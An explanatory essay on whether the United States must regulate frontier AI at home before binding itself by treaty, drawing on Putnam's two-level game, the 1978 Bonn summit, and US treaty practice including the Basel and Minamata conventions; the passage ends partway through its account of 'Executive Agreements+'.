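# Whether Domestic Regulation of Frontier AI Must Come Before Binding International Commitments

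## What does it mean for domestic regulation to come first?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train them. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set reporting requirements at 10^26, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals. Some governments already regulate these models at home. Many researchers also want governments to bind one another by treaty, which raises the question of whether a country can make a binding international commitment on frontier AI before it has any domestic law on the subject.

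In 1978 the United States restricted most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nine years later it signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, and went on to ratify it. In 1998 it signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases with no domestic law that could deliver the promised cuts, and it never ratified that treaty. These two cases fit the rule that a country must regulate at home before it can make a binding international commitment, but they also fit other rules, such as that regulating first only improves the odds of success. If domestic law is a requirement, a US–China treaty on AI has to wait for Congress, whereas if it only improves the odds, negotiators can start now and accept a higher risk of failure.

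### How a state becomes bound

A state becomes bound in steps, so a law can come "before" some of them and after others. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide for governments, describes the usual path for a treaty among many countries. With negotiation at the start and implementation at the end, it runs like this:

1. Negotiation. Governments settle a text. Nobody owes anyone anything yet.
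2. Signature. In the usual case a signatory takes on no positive duties under the treaty. It does have to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose while its ratification is pending.
3. Ratification. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a formal instrument, and the state deposits it with whoever keeps the treaty, often the UN Secretary-General. This act expresses the state's consent to be bound. A vote in the national parliament does not have that effect, even where the constitution demands one.
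4. Entry into force. The treaty starts to bind the state legally, on a date that depends on the treaty's own terms. Many treaties wait for a minimum number of ratifications.
5. Implementation. The state does what it promised, under laws it already has or under new implementing legislation.

The interval between signature and ratification matters most for whether domestic law or the international commitment comes first. According to the Handbook, it gives states time to seek domestic approval and pass any necessary laws before they take on the international obligation. There is generally no deadline for ratification, so a government can sign without any relevant law, spend years passing one, and ratify only when it is ready to comply.

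Some agreements don't have this interval. Some treaties let a state bind itself by signature alone, and the Handbook notes that this method is most common in treaties between two countries. This matters for AI because Washington and Beijing could well make a two-country deal. Other treaties allow provisional application, under which a state undertakes to carry out the obligations before it has finished its domestic procedures. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the state can end that arrangement at any time.

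### Binding and political commitments

This discussion concerns binding commitments, which are promises between states that create obligations under international law. Political commitments carry political weight but no legal obligation. Governments have used titles like "declaration" and "memorandum of understanding" for both kinds, so lawyers tell them apart by looking at whether the states intended to create legal obligations.

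International agreements on AI already include both binding and non-binding examples. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, count it among the first binding regulatory initiatives on AI. They class the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments including those of the United States and China recognised serious risks from frontier AI and resolved to cooperate on them, as soft law. A government that ignored the declaration would be embarrassed and might strain its relations with other governments, but it would not have broken international law.

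Whether domestic regulation has to come first matters mainly for binding commitments, since a president or prime minister can usually make a political commitment without any action by the legislature. How much it matters depends on the content, because a binding commitment may require little. Villalobos and Maas describe framework conventions as two-stage treaties in which states first accept loosely specified obligations, then fill them in through later protocols. A country with no frontier AI law might honestly join the first stage of such a treaty, because there would be little to carry out. It would be harder for that country to honestly join a treaty that capped training runs, because it would have to enforce the cap.

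### What "must" could mean

The claim that domestic regulation must come first can be a claim about law, a claim about politics, or a looser claim about odds.

As a legal claim, "domestic regulation must come first" means that some legal rule stops a state from binding itself internationally until it has regulated at home. International law has no such general rule. The Handbook presents the time before ratification as an opportunity to legislate, and a state that ratifies without the necessary law is still bound but risks breaching the agreement. Any such rule would have to come from a country's own constitution or statutes, so it may apply in some countries but not others, or only to one type of agreement.

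The political claim is that a government may lawfully make a binding international commitment before regulating at home, but will fail in practice. Legislators who have refused to regulate their own companies are unlikely to start because a foreign government wants them to. Other countries can see this and may doubt the commitment from the start. On this view, a state that signs a treaty without first passing a domestic law will either never ratify it or ratify it and then be unable to comply.

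The looser claim is that prior domestic regulation helps a country make binding international commitments. It gives officials experience, shows companies that they can operate under the rules, and gives negotiators an example to cite. A country without it might still make such commitments, but would be less likely to.

These claims need different evidence. Under the legal and political versions, binding commitments can never come first, at least in the countries those versions cover, so one good counterexample refutes either version. If a state lawfully ratified a treaty before it had any regulation on the subject, then passed the law and complied, prior regulation was neither legally required nor practically necessary for that kind of state and agreement. Such a case would not refute the claim about odds, which allows for exceptions.

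Suppose 40 governments consider joining a treaty. Twenty already regulate the subject, and 14 of them ratify and comply. Of the 20 that don't regulate it, 4 ratify and comply. Those 4 governments disprove the claim that prior domestic law is necessary. But governments with prior law still succeed more often, at a rate of 70% compared with 20%, and that difference is useful to a government deciding what to do first. In symbols, where C is a commitment that a state makes and keeps and L is a prior domestic law, necessity means that P(C | no L) = 0, while the claim about odds means only that P(C | L) > P(C | no L).

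Even a gap that wide would not prove that the law caused it. Public alarm about a hazard can produce both a domestic law and support for a treaty, and in that case passing the law without the alarm might do very little to bring about a treaty. So the claim about odds is the hardest of the three to refute, but it is also hard to establish.

The two American episodes now look less informative, because both fit all three claims. In the ozone case, there was a law and then a treaty. In the climate case, there was no law and no ratification. To tell the claims apart, we would need a case that neither episode provides, in which a state bound itself first and regulated afterwards.

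Someone who holds the political claim can respond to a counterexample by narrowing the claim, saying that perhaps small countries can bind themselves first but the United States can't, or can't on a technology in which it leads. That is a fair reply, since a treaty on an obscure subject is weak evidence about an industry this valuable. But the more they treat frontier AI as a special case, the less any historical case can support their claim either.

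### Three possible orders

Under a domestic-first order, a country regulates and then enters an international agreement on the same subject. Under a treaty-first order, governments agree on a text and national law follows. Under a parallel order, the government negotiates abroad while its legislature works on the law at home, and the agreement and the law can each change in response to the other.

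Treaty-first covers two situations that are easy to confuse. A state may sign a treaty, pass its law, and only then ratify, or it may ratify with no law in place and legislate afterwards. Both show that an agreement can come before regulation, but only the second shows that a country can become *bound* before it regulates. That is the stronger result and the one that bears on the question about AI. Anyone citing a historical case of treaty-first therefore has to give the date of ratification as well as the date of the treaty.

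Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers who favour international agreements over domestic regulation worry, among other things, that competition between states will lead each of them to neglect safety. If they are right, the same competition may stop each country from passing a strict law alone, so a treaty that has to wait for domestic law could be delayed for a long time. The parallel order partly solves this problem, because legislators can make a strict rule conditional on other countries accepting it too. A framework convention also suits the parallel order, since national laws can develop between the first agreement and the later protocols.

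### What would count as regulation

"Domestic frontier AI regulation" covers laws that give a government very different powers. Bills before the US Congress in 2026 illustrate the range.

The lightest kind of regulation is a duty of transparency. The FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors proposed it in July, would require developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Licensing goes further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model.

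Neither of these necessarily lets a government stop a company from training a model. A release licence doesn't cover a system that the developer builds and uses only internally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closer. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders, and a federal AI testing body could hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into development.

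Whether a country has regulated "first" depends on which of these powers the treaty requires. An agreement to share reports of dangerous incidents would need little more than a reporting duty at home. Scholefield and colleagues propose a much stronger treaty, under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development when the risks are unacceptable. A country with an excellent transparency law would be well prepared for the incident agreement but would have almost no power to carry out a pause.

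Domestic law must cover the training runs that a treaty covers, as well as give the government power to control them. Scholefield and colleagues found that treaty proposals set compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, generally lower than those in existing laws. If a national law covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and a treaty applied from 10^24, the government would have promised to control training runs that its own law did not cover.

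Voluntary arrangements between a government and its companies are harder to classify. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before release, but it confers no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September the White House added an accord with leading developers. Six companies are now due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These arrangements may change what companies do. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that the arrangements are firmer in practice than their wording implies. But a government that promises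 other states a certain result needs a way to obtain it when a company refuses, and a voluntary accord provides none. It therefore makes sense to count only legal duties and powers as regulation when asking whether regulation must come first.

### The position in December 2026

The United States and China have no binding agreement on frontier AI safety. In September they agreed to hold AI talks and set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that their presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither step limits the models that companies in either country may build. The United States also has no comprehensive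 federal law on frontier AI. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals are still before Congress or in draft.

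## How do domestic politics limit what a government can promise abroad?

A president who wants an AI treaty with China has to bargain with Congress, American AI companies and voters as well as Chinese officials. Most diplomacy works this way. Robert Strauss, who negotiated for the United States in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, recalled spending as much time on American industry, unions and members of Congress as on foreign governments. The political scientist Robert Putnam quotes him in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which introduced the two-level game, a model in which a leader bargains abroad and at home at the same time. Putnam wanted to know when and how each kind of bargaining affects the other. His model helps assess the political claim that a government will fail if it makes international commitments before regulating at home, because it identifies what a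 domestic law would have to change for the order to matter.

### Two levels of bargaining

Putnam splits a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, the governments' negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents decide separately whether to ratify it. In practice the stages overlap. Leaders consult at home before the talks start, and an expected rejection can end the talks without a vote. Putnam's example is the arms-for-hostages deal that the governments of the United States and Iran both seem to have wanted, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public.

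"Ratification" here means any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out an agreement, not only the formal act that makes a treaty binding. A Senate vote counts, and so does the cooperation of labour unions in a country that has promised its lenders austerity. Ratification does not have to be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. Leaders in Beijing therefore also need a form of ratification, though outsiders can see less of it.

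The model's one formal rule is that both sides must ratify the same text. If one legislature amends the agreement, the negotiators must reopen talks unless the other side accepts the change. Constituents therefore compare the deal with no deal, rather than with the deal they would have written.

A country's win-set is the set of all international agreements that would get the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. A deal between two countries is possible only if their win-sets overlap, which is more likely when the win-sets are larger. Before the Falklands war, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons. Putnam interprets this as a case in which the win-sets did not overlap at all.

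In this model, a domestic law matters to the extent that it changes what constituents will accept or makes other governments more confident that the country can keep its commitments. The law does not have to come before the international agreement.

### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam names three influences on the size of a win-set: preferences and coalitions at home, political institutions, and the negotiators' own strategies.

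When constituents would lose little if the talks failed, they will accept a narrower range of agreements (a smaller "win-set"). Putnam therefore expects self-sufficient countries like the United States to make fewer agreements than small, open ones and to drive harder bargains.

The kind of disagreement at home also affects whether a government can make a deal. On some issues, such as arms control, nearly everyone wants the same thing and people differ only over how much to risk for it. Hardly anyone complains that a treaty cuts the other side's weapons too deeply. On these issues, hardliners just make a deal harder to ratify. When people want different things, a divided country may find it easier to reach a deal than a united one.

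Putnam shows this with numbers. Call the two possible deals X and Y:

- 45% of constituents prefer X to no deal, and no deal to Y.
- 45% prefer Y to no deal, and no deal to X.
- 10% like Y best but would take X over nothing.

X and Y each beat no deal by 55 to 45, so the negotiators can agree to either one and it will pass. If instead 90% belonged to the first group and 10% to the last, only X would pass.

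Legislating first can prevent an international agreement. Suppose a legislature would ratify an agreement on X, but chooses Y over X by 55 to 45 in a purely domestic vote. If it holds that vote before the talks and orders its negotiators to accept only Y, they can no longer agree to X. If the other country can accept only X, there will be no agreement. Putnam concludes more generally that binding instructions can exclude agreements that both countries would have approved.

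Among institutions, voting rules have the clearest effect. A two-thirds requirement, such as the US Senate's for treaties, almost always produces a smaller win-set than a simple majority. Strong party discipline makes the win-set larger because a leader can count on more votes. Countries can also change their procedures. A 1974 US trade law guaranteed a yes-or-no vote in Congress on the next trade deal and set up private-sector committees to keep industry in touch with the negotiators. The law came before the international agreement, but it dealt with how Congress would approve the deal and did not regulate industry.

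Negotiators can also offer legislators benefits in return for their votes. To win over wavering senators for the Panama Canal Treaty, President Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects, among other inducements. The foreign deal itself can also provide something that domestic politics can't. Suppose most legislators oppose a policy, but some of them would accept it in return for more export jobs. An agreement with a foreign government can create demand for those exports, which legislators can't do by themselves. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, and it doesn't require anyone to change their mind about the policy. Restraint by foreign developers of frontier AI could play the same role. A senator who opposes limits on American companies alone might vote for limits that also apply to Chinese ones.

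### Promises that a leader can't keep

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its promise but breaks it because it benefits from cheating, from involuntary defection, in which the leader can't keep the promise because domestic ratification fails. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress failed to approve the change. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato of Japan similarly couldn't keep a promise about textiles he had made to President Nixon.

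Fear of involuntary defection can be enough to prevent a deal. According to Putnam, a key obstacle to Western economic coordination between 1985 and 1987 was German doubt that the Reagan administration could carry out its promise to cut the budget deficit, however sincere the president was. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell involuntary defection from voluntary defection, and a leader who has decided to cheat has a reason to blame the legislature.

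Passing a domestic law first helps mainly with involuntary defection. If American companies already had to obey a limit on training runs, China would have less reason to worry that Congress would never enact one, but it would still have to worry about voluntary defection, since a government that wants to cheat can stop enforcing its own law.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam built his model around a case in which governments kept their promises. In the mid-1970s the United States wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the West recover from the first oil shock. The Germans and Japanese replied that countries that had managed their economies carefully shouldn't have to bail out those that had overspent. German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt also led complaints about how much oil the United States imported. US price controls kept domestic oil below the world price, which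 encouraged consumption.

The leaders of seven countries agreed on a package of commitments in Bonn on 16 and 17 July 1978. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany promised extra stimulus worth up to 1% of national output, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth. The G7 Research Group's copy of the *Declaration* (1978) says that the United States "remains determined" to raise its oil prices to the world level by the end of 1980.

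The leaders considered their domestic audiences even while settling the wording. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting*, Carter asked Schmidt for the highest figure he was willing to mention, and Schmidt put 1% at 13 billion marks. Fukuda told the others they could quote him as saying 7%, but he didn't want the number in the declaration because it would bring criticism in Japan. He eventually accepted a formula of 1.5 points above the previous year's growth of about 5.4%, which comes to about 6.9%.

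Putnam argues that the deal was possible because each government contained a faction that already wanted what the other governments were demanding. In Germany, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry favoured stimulus, but the Finance Ministry, the central bank and a coalition partner opposed it. Schmidt posed as reluctant and, in the phrase Putnam reports, "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. Japan's trade ministry used American pressure against its own Ministry of Finance. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. These factions had too little support to win alone, and Putnam concludes that foreign pressure would also have failed without them. He admits that it is harder to establish what would have happened without the summit.

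Carter made his promise while Congress was deadlocked over oil. Before the summit, he was advised to be ready to assure the others that he would raise prices by administrative action if Congress hadn't approved a proposed oil tax by the end of 1978. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published this advice. Congress didn't adopt his oil proposals, and in April 1979 he announced that he would lift the price controls gradually from 1 June. In *Energy Address to the Nation*, Carter (1979) explained that existing law already gave him the authority to do so. That law was the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975.

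So Carter needed support from a faction at home, but he didn't need a new law. This counts against the view that a legislature must act before a leader can make a credible promise. But an earlier Congress had given Carter the legal power to do what he promised, so his case doesn't show that a leader can promise something without the legal power to deliver it.

The oil promise was also unusually easy to keep. Carter had promised to remove controls that were already due to end by September 1981 under the 1975 law. His own schedule ended then too, nine months after the date in the declaration. Only a new act of Congress could have stopped him, so the deadlock helped him keep his promise. With frontier AI, deadlock makes a promise to regulate harder to keep, because it leaves the companies unregulated. Still, Putnam reports that both supporters and opponents of lifting the controls thought the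 Bonn commitment was instrumental in Carter's decision.

After the summit, Congress did pass a set of energy laws that addressed another part of the American pledge, which was to save about 2.5 million barrels of imported oil a day by 1985. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on those laws quotes a State Department estimate from October 1978 that they would save 2.4 to 3.0 million barrels a day, enough to meet the commitment. Although the laws came after the promise, the summit may have had little to do with their passage, because negotiators from the two houses of Congress had already agreed on four of the bills before Carter went to Bonn.

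Bonn is a limited guide to a US–China AI treaty for two further reasons. The declaration was a political commitment, and it ended with the leaders saying that they would seek support from their parliaments and publics. It was also an agreement among allies. Putnam expects foreign pressure to cause a backlash more often when the public regards its source as an adversary, so Chinese demands may not help American supporters of AI regulation the way American demands helped Schmidt.

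### How a domestic law could create or block a deal

Suppose two countries are negotiating a minimum standard for frontier AI, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 100. Country A's legislature would accept any standard from 20 to 40, and Country B's would accept any from 45 to 80. These ranges don't overlap, so even skilled negotiators could not reach a deal that both legislatures would accept.

Now A passes a domestic law at 50. A's companies fight the law and lose. Once they have to meet 50, a treaty at 45 or 50 costs them nothing extra and raises costs for their competitors in B. Some would accept a little more than 50 if their rivals had to match it. The companies begin to lobby for a treaty, and A's range widens to 20–60. The two countries can now agree on anything from 45 to 60.

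If A accepts standards from a₁ to a₂ and B accepts standards from b₁ to b₂, they can reach a deal when max(a₁, b₁) ≤ min(a₂, b₂). This condition fails before the law, since 45 > 40, and holds after it, since 45 ≤ 60.

A weak law can have the opposite effect. Suppose A's legislature passes a law at 40 as a settlement, in which the companies drop their opposition in return for legislators' assurance that nothing stricter will follow. A treaty at 45 would break that bargain. Without the law, a serious accident might have raised the most A would accept to 50, making deals from 45 to 50 possible. With the law in place, legislators hold to 40 and the talks fail. Putnam cites Henry Kissinger's remark that governments show "an increasing reluctance to hazard a hard-won domestic consensus" in international talks.

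| Situation in country A | A accepts | B accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No domestic law | 20–40 | 45–80 | None |
| Law at 50, and companies want rivals to match it | 20–60 | 45–80 | 45–60 |
| No law, but an accident causes alarm | 20–50 | 45–80 | 45–50 |
| Law at 40 that acts as a ceiling, then the same accident | 20–40 | 45–80 | None |

These numbers are invented, and the second row depends on how companies react. Companies might instead spend their money on getting the law repealed, which could leave A's range unchanged. A could also reach 60 without a prior law, for example if B offered a trade concession that won over A's undecided legislators.

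### Tying the negotiator's hands

A large win-set also has a disadvantage, because a negotiator whose constituents would accept almost anything is easy to push around. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960, in a passage that Putnam quotes, that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". One of Schelling's examples is an American executive that negotiates under legislative authority, with its position constrained by law, so other governments can see that the position is firm. Carter's Secretary of State used the same kind of leverage when he warned Panama that any canal treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

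In the example above, suppose A's government wants as weak a standard as it can get. With a range of 20–60, B can push the standard up to 60. If A's law instead led its legislature to refuse anything above 50, the possible deals would run from 45 to 50, which suits A better. But if the legislature refused anything above 44, there would be no deal. Schelling recognised the danger that a negotiator can end up with a fixed position that the other side is unable to meet, and the talks break down.

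B can also narrow the range of possible deals. If B's legislature raised its minimum from 45 to 55 and A still accepted up to 60, only deals from 55 to 60 would remain. If it raised the minimum to 65, no deal would be possible. This is a problem for the domestic-first order when both countries follow it, because each might pass a law that makes sense at home and then find that the two laws rule out every deal.

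Domestic opposition strengthens a negotiator's position only if the other side believes it is a real constraint. Putnam notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can't cite such opposition as credibly as diplomats from a democracy. Washington could probably use this tactic more than Beijing, but Beijing would also have more reason to doubt that Washington could keep its promises.

### How well the model holds up

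Putnam called his model a metaphor and hoped others would formalise it. One puzzle was why ratification ever fails, since negotiators who knew exactly what their constituents would accept would never bring home a deal they would reject. Iida's *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993) used a formal version of the model to separate uncertainty between governments from uncertainty within a country. When only the first kind exists, domestic constraints may or may not strengthen a negotiator's bargaining position, but they don't make ratification difficult. When there is uncertainty about domestic politics, ratification is no longer guaranteed. Iida's *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (1996) likewise found that incomplete information about domestic actors' preferences was crucial to explaining failed ratification.

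This suggests another reason to regulate first. A recorded vote on a domestic law shows everyone, including foreign governments, how much regulation the legislature will accept. If Congress passed a strict licensing law for frontier models, other countries could be more confident that it would approve a treaty of similar strictness. However, Iida also found that polling constituents before a negotiation can lead them to vote strategically, which makes the domestic constraints worse. Legislators who expect their vote to influence talks with China might support a tougher position than they would finally accept.

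Historical case studies give the model broader but looser support. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collects eleven, on subjects from arms deals among allies to bargaining with the International Monetary Fund, and includes a failure, the World Economic Conference of 1933. Such cases can show that leaders bargain on two levels, but they are weaker tests of the model's predictions because the people writing them already know how each negotiation ended.

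One archival study, Milne's *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (2010), disputes Putnam's account of what leaders want. It examines the talks on ending the Vietnam War, which took place during a US presidential election. On Putnam's account, President Lyndon Johnson should have been reluctant to hurt his own party. Milne argues that Johnson was relaxed about a victory for the Republican, Richard Nixon, because the Democratic candidate, Vice President Hubert Humphrey, cared less about defending South Vietnam than Johnson did. Milne concludes that this disproves Putnam's thesis.

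Milne's case counts against the simpler version of the model, in which leaders just serve their constituents, but "disproves" seems too strong. Putnam says that leaders will *normally* put domestic politics first, and he lists a leader's own view of the national interest among the possible motives. He also gives leaders a veto over deals that their constituents would accept. In 1919, by his account, perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with reservations that Britain and France could also accept, but President Woodrow Wilson refused. Two countries could have overlapping win-sets on AI and still get no treaty because one leader didn't want it.

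The more serious weakness is that researchers seldom measure win-sets before a negotiation. If they infer the win-set from the result, the model can't be wrong, because any treaty that passed is counted as inside the win-set and any that failed as outside it. Negotiators are not much better informed. Putnam found that those at Bonn were usually mistaken about politics in the other countries, and that most American officials didn't understand Schmidt's strategy.

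Win-sets can also change during the talks. One reluctant German came to support the Bonn stimulus plan because even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, had endorsed it. A careful vote count before the summit would have listed him as an opponent. To find out whether domestic laws widen win-sets, researchers would need to record, before and after a law passes, which treaties legislators would accept, and compare the change with that in similar countries that passed no law.

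## When does US law require legislation before the country can be bound?

Putnam used "ratification" to mean any domestic decision that an agreement needs. In the United States, that decision depends on the agreement's legal form, which the president can often choose. The Constitution describes only one form, the treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present (67 if all 100 attend). But scholars estimate that more than 90% of the country's binding agreements take another form, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), an overview of the law for Congress.

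International lawyers call every binding agreement between states a treaty. American lawyers usually reserve the word for agreements that the Senate approves, known as Article II treaties after the part of the Constitution that provides for them, and call the rest executive agreements. This distinction is one of domestic law, and a foreign government can hold the United States to either kind of agreement.

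### The routes to a binding agreement

| Route | Who has to approve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, after which the president ratifies | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress, through an ordinary law | US–Mexico–Canada trade agreement |
| Executive agreement under an earlier treaty | Nobody new, if the earlier treaty authorises it | The agreement behind the Guantánamo Bay naval base |
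| Sole executive agreement | Nobody, if the president's own constitutional powers cover the subject | The 1973 Vietnam peace agreement |

Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement before or after the negotiations. In the CLOUD Act of 2018, it authorised the executive branch to make data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments. Congress approved the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement after negotiations had finished, in the same law that implemented the deal.

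No court has set a rule for which agreements must go to the Senate. When opponents of NAFTA, the earlier North American trade deal, argued that it should have gone there, a federal appeals court called this a political question, meaning one for the president and Congress to settle. The State Department decides by weighing eight factors, including how far an agreement commits the whole nation or exposes it to risk, whether it is meant to affect state laws, what Congress prefers, and whether it can take effect without new legislation. The first two factors could favour sending a cap on frontier training runs to the Senate, while a domestic law that already let the government enforce the cap would favour an executive agreement.

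The rule is stricter for arms control. A 1961 statute generally bars the executive branch from obliging the country to limit its forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" except through a treaty or further legislation. This might apply to a deal with China that restricted military AI. It probably wouldn't apply to a cap on commercial models, though that would be harder to determine if the armed forces relied on the same models.

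### Bound abroad, unchanged at home

Some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning they have the force of federal law as soon as the treaty takes effect for the United States. Others, called non-self-executing, bind the United States under international law, but until Congress passes implementing legislation, courts can't enforce them and existing domestic law doesn't change.

The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas*. José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, and the authorities had not told him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of other Mexican prisoners, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) concluded from the language of the treaties that the president and Senate had not meant them to create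 enforceable domestic law. The president's memorandum could not make them enforceable either, so Texas could keep applying its own procedural rules, even though the United States was still obliged under international law to review the cases.

If the Senate approved a non-self-executing treaty that capped training runs and the president ratified it, the United States would be obligated to other countries to comply with the cap, even if Congress passed no implementing legislation. Until Congress acted, an American company could exceed the cap without breaking American law, and a presidential order to stop would bind the company only if some other law supported it.

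Making the treaty self-executing would solve part of this problem. Mulligan cites lower-court decisions suggesting that a treaty cannot by itself create crimes, raise revenue or spend public money, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. A self-executing cap might therefore bind companies but come with no criminal penalties and no budget for inspectors. It is also unclear whether Congress would have to supply either. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives was obliged to fund a treaty with Britain, while James Madison held that the House had to use its own judgement, and the dispute remains unsettled. Congress does have wide power to implement a treaty under the Supreme Court's 1920 decision in *Missouri v. Holland*.

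### Thirty-four years of waiting on Basel

According to Yang (2015), in *The Minamata Convention on Mercury and the Future of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, the State Department avoids breaches of this kind by waiting to deposit the document that would make the United States a party until all the legal authority needed for compliance is in place. Yang was a senior lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would have to carry out many of these treaties. The Constitution does not require legislation to come first, so the executive branch follows this practice out of its own caution.

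That caution has kept the United States from ratifying the Basel Convention for decades. The 1989 convention requires exporters of hazardous waste to notify the receiving country and get its consent. The United States signed in 1990, and the Senate consented to ratification without objection on 11 August 1992, as Yang and Fulton (2017) recount in *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the Basel Convention on Hazardous Wastes*. The State Department told the Senate that it would not ratify until Congress had passed implementing legislation, and Congress never did. By August 2024, 190 countries were parties to the convention, according to EPA's *The Basel Convention*, and the United States was still only a signatory.

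The United States already had domestic law on the subject when President George H. W. Bush sent the convention to the Senate. In his message, published in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991), he noted that the country had been one of the first to ban hazardous waste exports that lacked the importing country's consent, and that a bill his administration supported had recently gone to Congress. But the existing law did not go far enough. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* identifies two of the gaps. The law did not require waste shippers to obtain assurances that the receiving facility would dispose of the waste soundly, and it did not give the government the power to bring shipments back.

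So a country can regulate first and still be unable to join a treaty because its law falls slightly short of what the treaty requires. The Basel Convention easily won the two-thirds Senate vote, which is usually considered the hard part, but the ordinary bill it also needed failed. Perhaps senators found it easy to consent because the treaty couldn't take effect without another law. Either way, 67 votes for an AI treaty would not be enough if the treaty also needed a statute.

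Yang and Fulton, both former EPA lawyers, dispute that the US needs new legislation to ratify the Basel Convention. They argue that the president could fill the gaps with existing powers, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to control some foreign economic dealings in a declared emergency. They say government lawyers have been demanding nearly guaranteed compliance in every conceivable case, when "substantial compliance" would do. Both advocate ratification, and no administration has ratified the convention on the basis of their argument. But it does show that whether US law requires legislation can depend on how much risk of a breach the government's lawyers will tolerate.

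Yang lists two other chemicals treaties that the United States had signed but not ratified when he wrote in 2015. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 requires prior consent for trade in certain hazardous chemicals, and the Stockholm Convention restricts pollutants that persist in the environment. The prevailing view in Washington was that both needed new legislation. Unlike Basel, they also still needed the Senate's consent.

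### Why the mercury treaty was different

The Minamata Convention on mercury, which opened for signature in October 2013, is at least as demanding of governments as Basel. It bans new mercury mines, phases out many products that contain mercury, and requires controls on emissions from sources such as coal-fired power plants. Yet the United States became the first country to join, without a Senate vote. It signed the convention and deposited its acceptance on 6 November 2013, according to EPA's *Minamata Convention on Mercury*.

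The State Department said the country could meet its treaty obligations "under existing legislative and regulatory authority", in a statement published by the UN's environment programme (UNEP 2013). Yang considers this existing authority the main reason the administration could skip the Senate. If the treaty had needed a new statute, he points out, an executive agreement would have been no quicker, since the United States would still have waited for Congress.

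The treaty's wording also helped. For new sources of emissions, Minamata requires the "best available techniques", a standard American regulators had applied to pollution since the 1970s, and it leaves countries some choice over what counts as best. Negotiators can therefore close a gap between a treaty and national law either by waiting for the law to change or by writing obligations that countries can already meet under existing law. The second approach risks a treaty that changes little, though Minamata could still change behaviour in countries with weaker controls.

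### "Executive Agreements+" and its critics

Minamata doesn't fit neatly into the routes in the table. Congress had given the government power to regulate mercury but had not authorised the president to join a mercury treaty. In *Executive Agreements Plus*, Bodansky and Spiro (2016) propose a fourth category of executive agreement (often written "Executive Agreements+") for agreements that Congress has supported through its legislation without specifically authorising them. They argue that presidents have long made such agreements and that lawyers had failed to notice the pattern. The Paris Agreement on climate change, which President Obama was preparing to join, was an example at the time.

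On this theory, as Mulligan summarises it, a president can make the agreement without pointing to a specific authorising source, provided that:

- the president already has the domestic authority to carry it out;
- it requires no change to domestic law;
- Congress has not expressly opposed it.

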